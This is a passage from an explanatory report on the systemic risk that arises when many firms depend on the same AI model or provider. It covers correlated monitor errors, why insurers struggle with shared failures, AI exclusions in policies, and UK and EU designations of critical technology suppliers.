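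Adding monitors helps less if they all rely on the same evidence. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same log, so a single false entry can mislead them all. If half of the variance in each monitor's error is common to all of them, five monitors reduce the variance of their average error by 40%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 50%. A monitor that reads the bank's own records would be more useful than a sixth monitor reading the same log.

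### Why insurers struggle with shared failures

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects $10 million in claims a year. If the failures are independent, $20 million covers the claims in more than 199 years out of 200. If one shared fault causes all the failures, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

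The insurer must have this money available before the claims arrive. Suppose it raises whatever the premiums do not cover from investors, who want a return of 8% a year for taking the risk.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money the insurer needs | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per firm | About $10,700 | About $83,000 |

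Few firms would pay $83,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer could instead cap its total payment for a single event at $100 million, but then each firm would get only a tenth of its loss back. Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and spread risks around the world. Spreading risks this way works well for earthquakes, because an earthquake in Japan does not cause one in Chile, but a fault in a widely used AI model could produce claims in both countries on the same day.

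Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to policies for products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that covers any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG also filed AI exclusions with American regulators, but said it had no plans to use them at that time. Insurers don't always add the exclusions available to them to their policies, so these documents do not show how many firms have lost cover.

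These exclusions mainly concern claims that others bring against the firm. A firm's own lost income during an outage usually falls under cyber or business interruption insurance. These policies often pay only for losses after the first eight to twelve hours, so they would pay nothing for a three-hour outage at an AI provider.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. This suits silent errors better than a policy that depends on an outage, but the firm has to measure how well its system worked initially. Google Cloud announced the same year that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re would offer its customers insurance that includes AI risks. Because these customers all rely on one provider, they could fail together, so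 the insurers need to limit how much they cover in total.

Insurers could also charge a firm more if it runs on the same model as their other clients, because it adds more to the insurer's losses in its worst year than a firm on a different model. The higher premium would charge firms for a risk they otherwise have little reason to consider. To set it, insurers would need to know which models each client uses, including those inside other software. Insurers may also make the same mistakes as one another. Blier-Wong (2026) points out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that insurers that reuse the same models come to depend on shared predictions and providers. If those predictions were too optimistic, many insurers would charge too little for the same risk.

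Governments can cover losses that private insurers cannot, as Britain and the United States do for terrorism insurance. Similar support for AI failures would compensate suppliers and workers who had no say in the choice of system. It would also make the shared system cheaper to choose, unless the government charged the firms that use it.

### What financial supervisors have done

In Britain, HM Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the company jointly. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for the next 18 months.

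In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. On 1 April, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the criticism and listed the Bank's work (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

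According to Breeden, the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in ways that would create systemic risk, but the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had therefore asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was also studying how AI could affect the economy and markets, and working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. With authorities in other countries, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might buy or sell together. These are sensible choices, but most were still in progress in April.

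Operational tests will show more about shared failures if the Bank looks at firms' plans together. Suppose ten banks use the same AI provider, and each plans to move its work to the same second provider in an outage. Each plan may work when that bank tests it alone, but if the second provider has room for only three banks, the other seven plans will fail in a real outage.

The first designations followed in July. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third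 parties*, reported that a second round on 17 November added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated companies. The regime therefore covers an outage that begins at a designated cloud company, but not one that begins in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems, even if it stops the same work at the same banks. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but designation does not automatically cover those models because oversight applies only to services that are systemic for finance. According to Mondaq, the Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026),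 but The Paypers reports that the government expects the number to stay small.

The European Union acted earlier with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. Shelby notes that these duties cover an AI system if it supports a financial service. In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. None of the 19 is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers, as Insurance Journal's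 *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reported. An outage at one of these suppliers can affect banks in both Britain and the EU.

The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies. It published reports on AI in 2017, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 report, on how to monitor the use of AI and the weaknesses it creates, found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring. In 2026 the Board prioritized describing sound practices for financial firms that use AI, according to Breeden, but it cannot force any country to adopt them.

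Financial rules also work better for outages than for silent errors. British firms have to set an impact tolerance for each important service, usually the longest interruption that customers and markets could bear. A silent error never exceeds that limit, because the service does not stop. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit on how inaccurate a model can become before they treat the service as failed. For instance, a bank could switch to its fallback if a daily sample showed that more than 2% of lending decisions were wrong. This is a good idea when someone can check a decision within days. If a loan takes two years to default, the bank would have to rely on warning signs, such as a sudden change in the kind of borrowers it accepts.

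### What the rules miss outside finance

Hardly any of these safeguards apply to a thousand ordinary firms that use the same AI system to approve invoices. The critical third parties regime protects the financial system, so the Treasury could not designate a provider merely because hauliers, food wholesalers and builders depend on it. Those firms generally don't have to identify their important services, test a fallback or tell a regulator when their AI system fails. Yet if they all stop paying suppliers, banks will soon see more overdrafts and missed loan payments.

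Some rules apply beyond finance. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It mainly concerns network and computer security, so it could easily fail to cover a model that misjudges invoices without any attack or interruption. The EU's AI Act covers matters such as safety, transparency and human oversight. Shelby argues that a firm can meet such requirements and still depend on one AI system it cannot replace.

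Extending the full financial regime to every firm would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. A bakery that can order flour by telephone, for example, does not need a formal impact tolerance. The rules would do more good for firms that are hard to replace, such as a region's main food distributor or a payroll company that pays a million people. Regulators could also look for groups of small firms that depend on the same system, because ten hauliers failing together can do as much harm as one large distributor failing.

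To find such groups, regulators need to know which firms use which model. Software companies could tell customers which AI models and cloud regions their products rely on. They already have this information, so the cost should be low, although some would object to revealing it to competitors. Without this disclosure, a firm may pay for two bookkeeping products to protect itself against an outage, then discover only during one that both use the same model.
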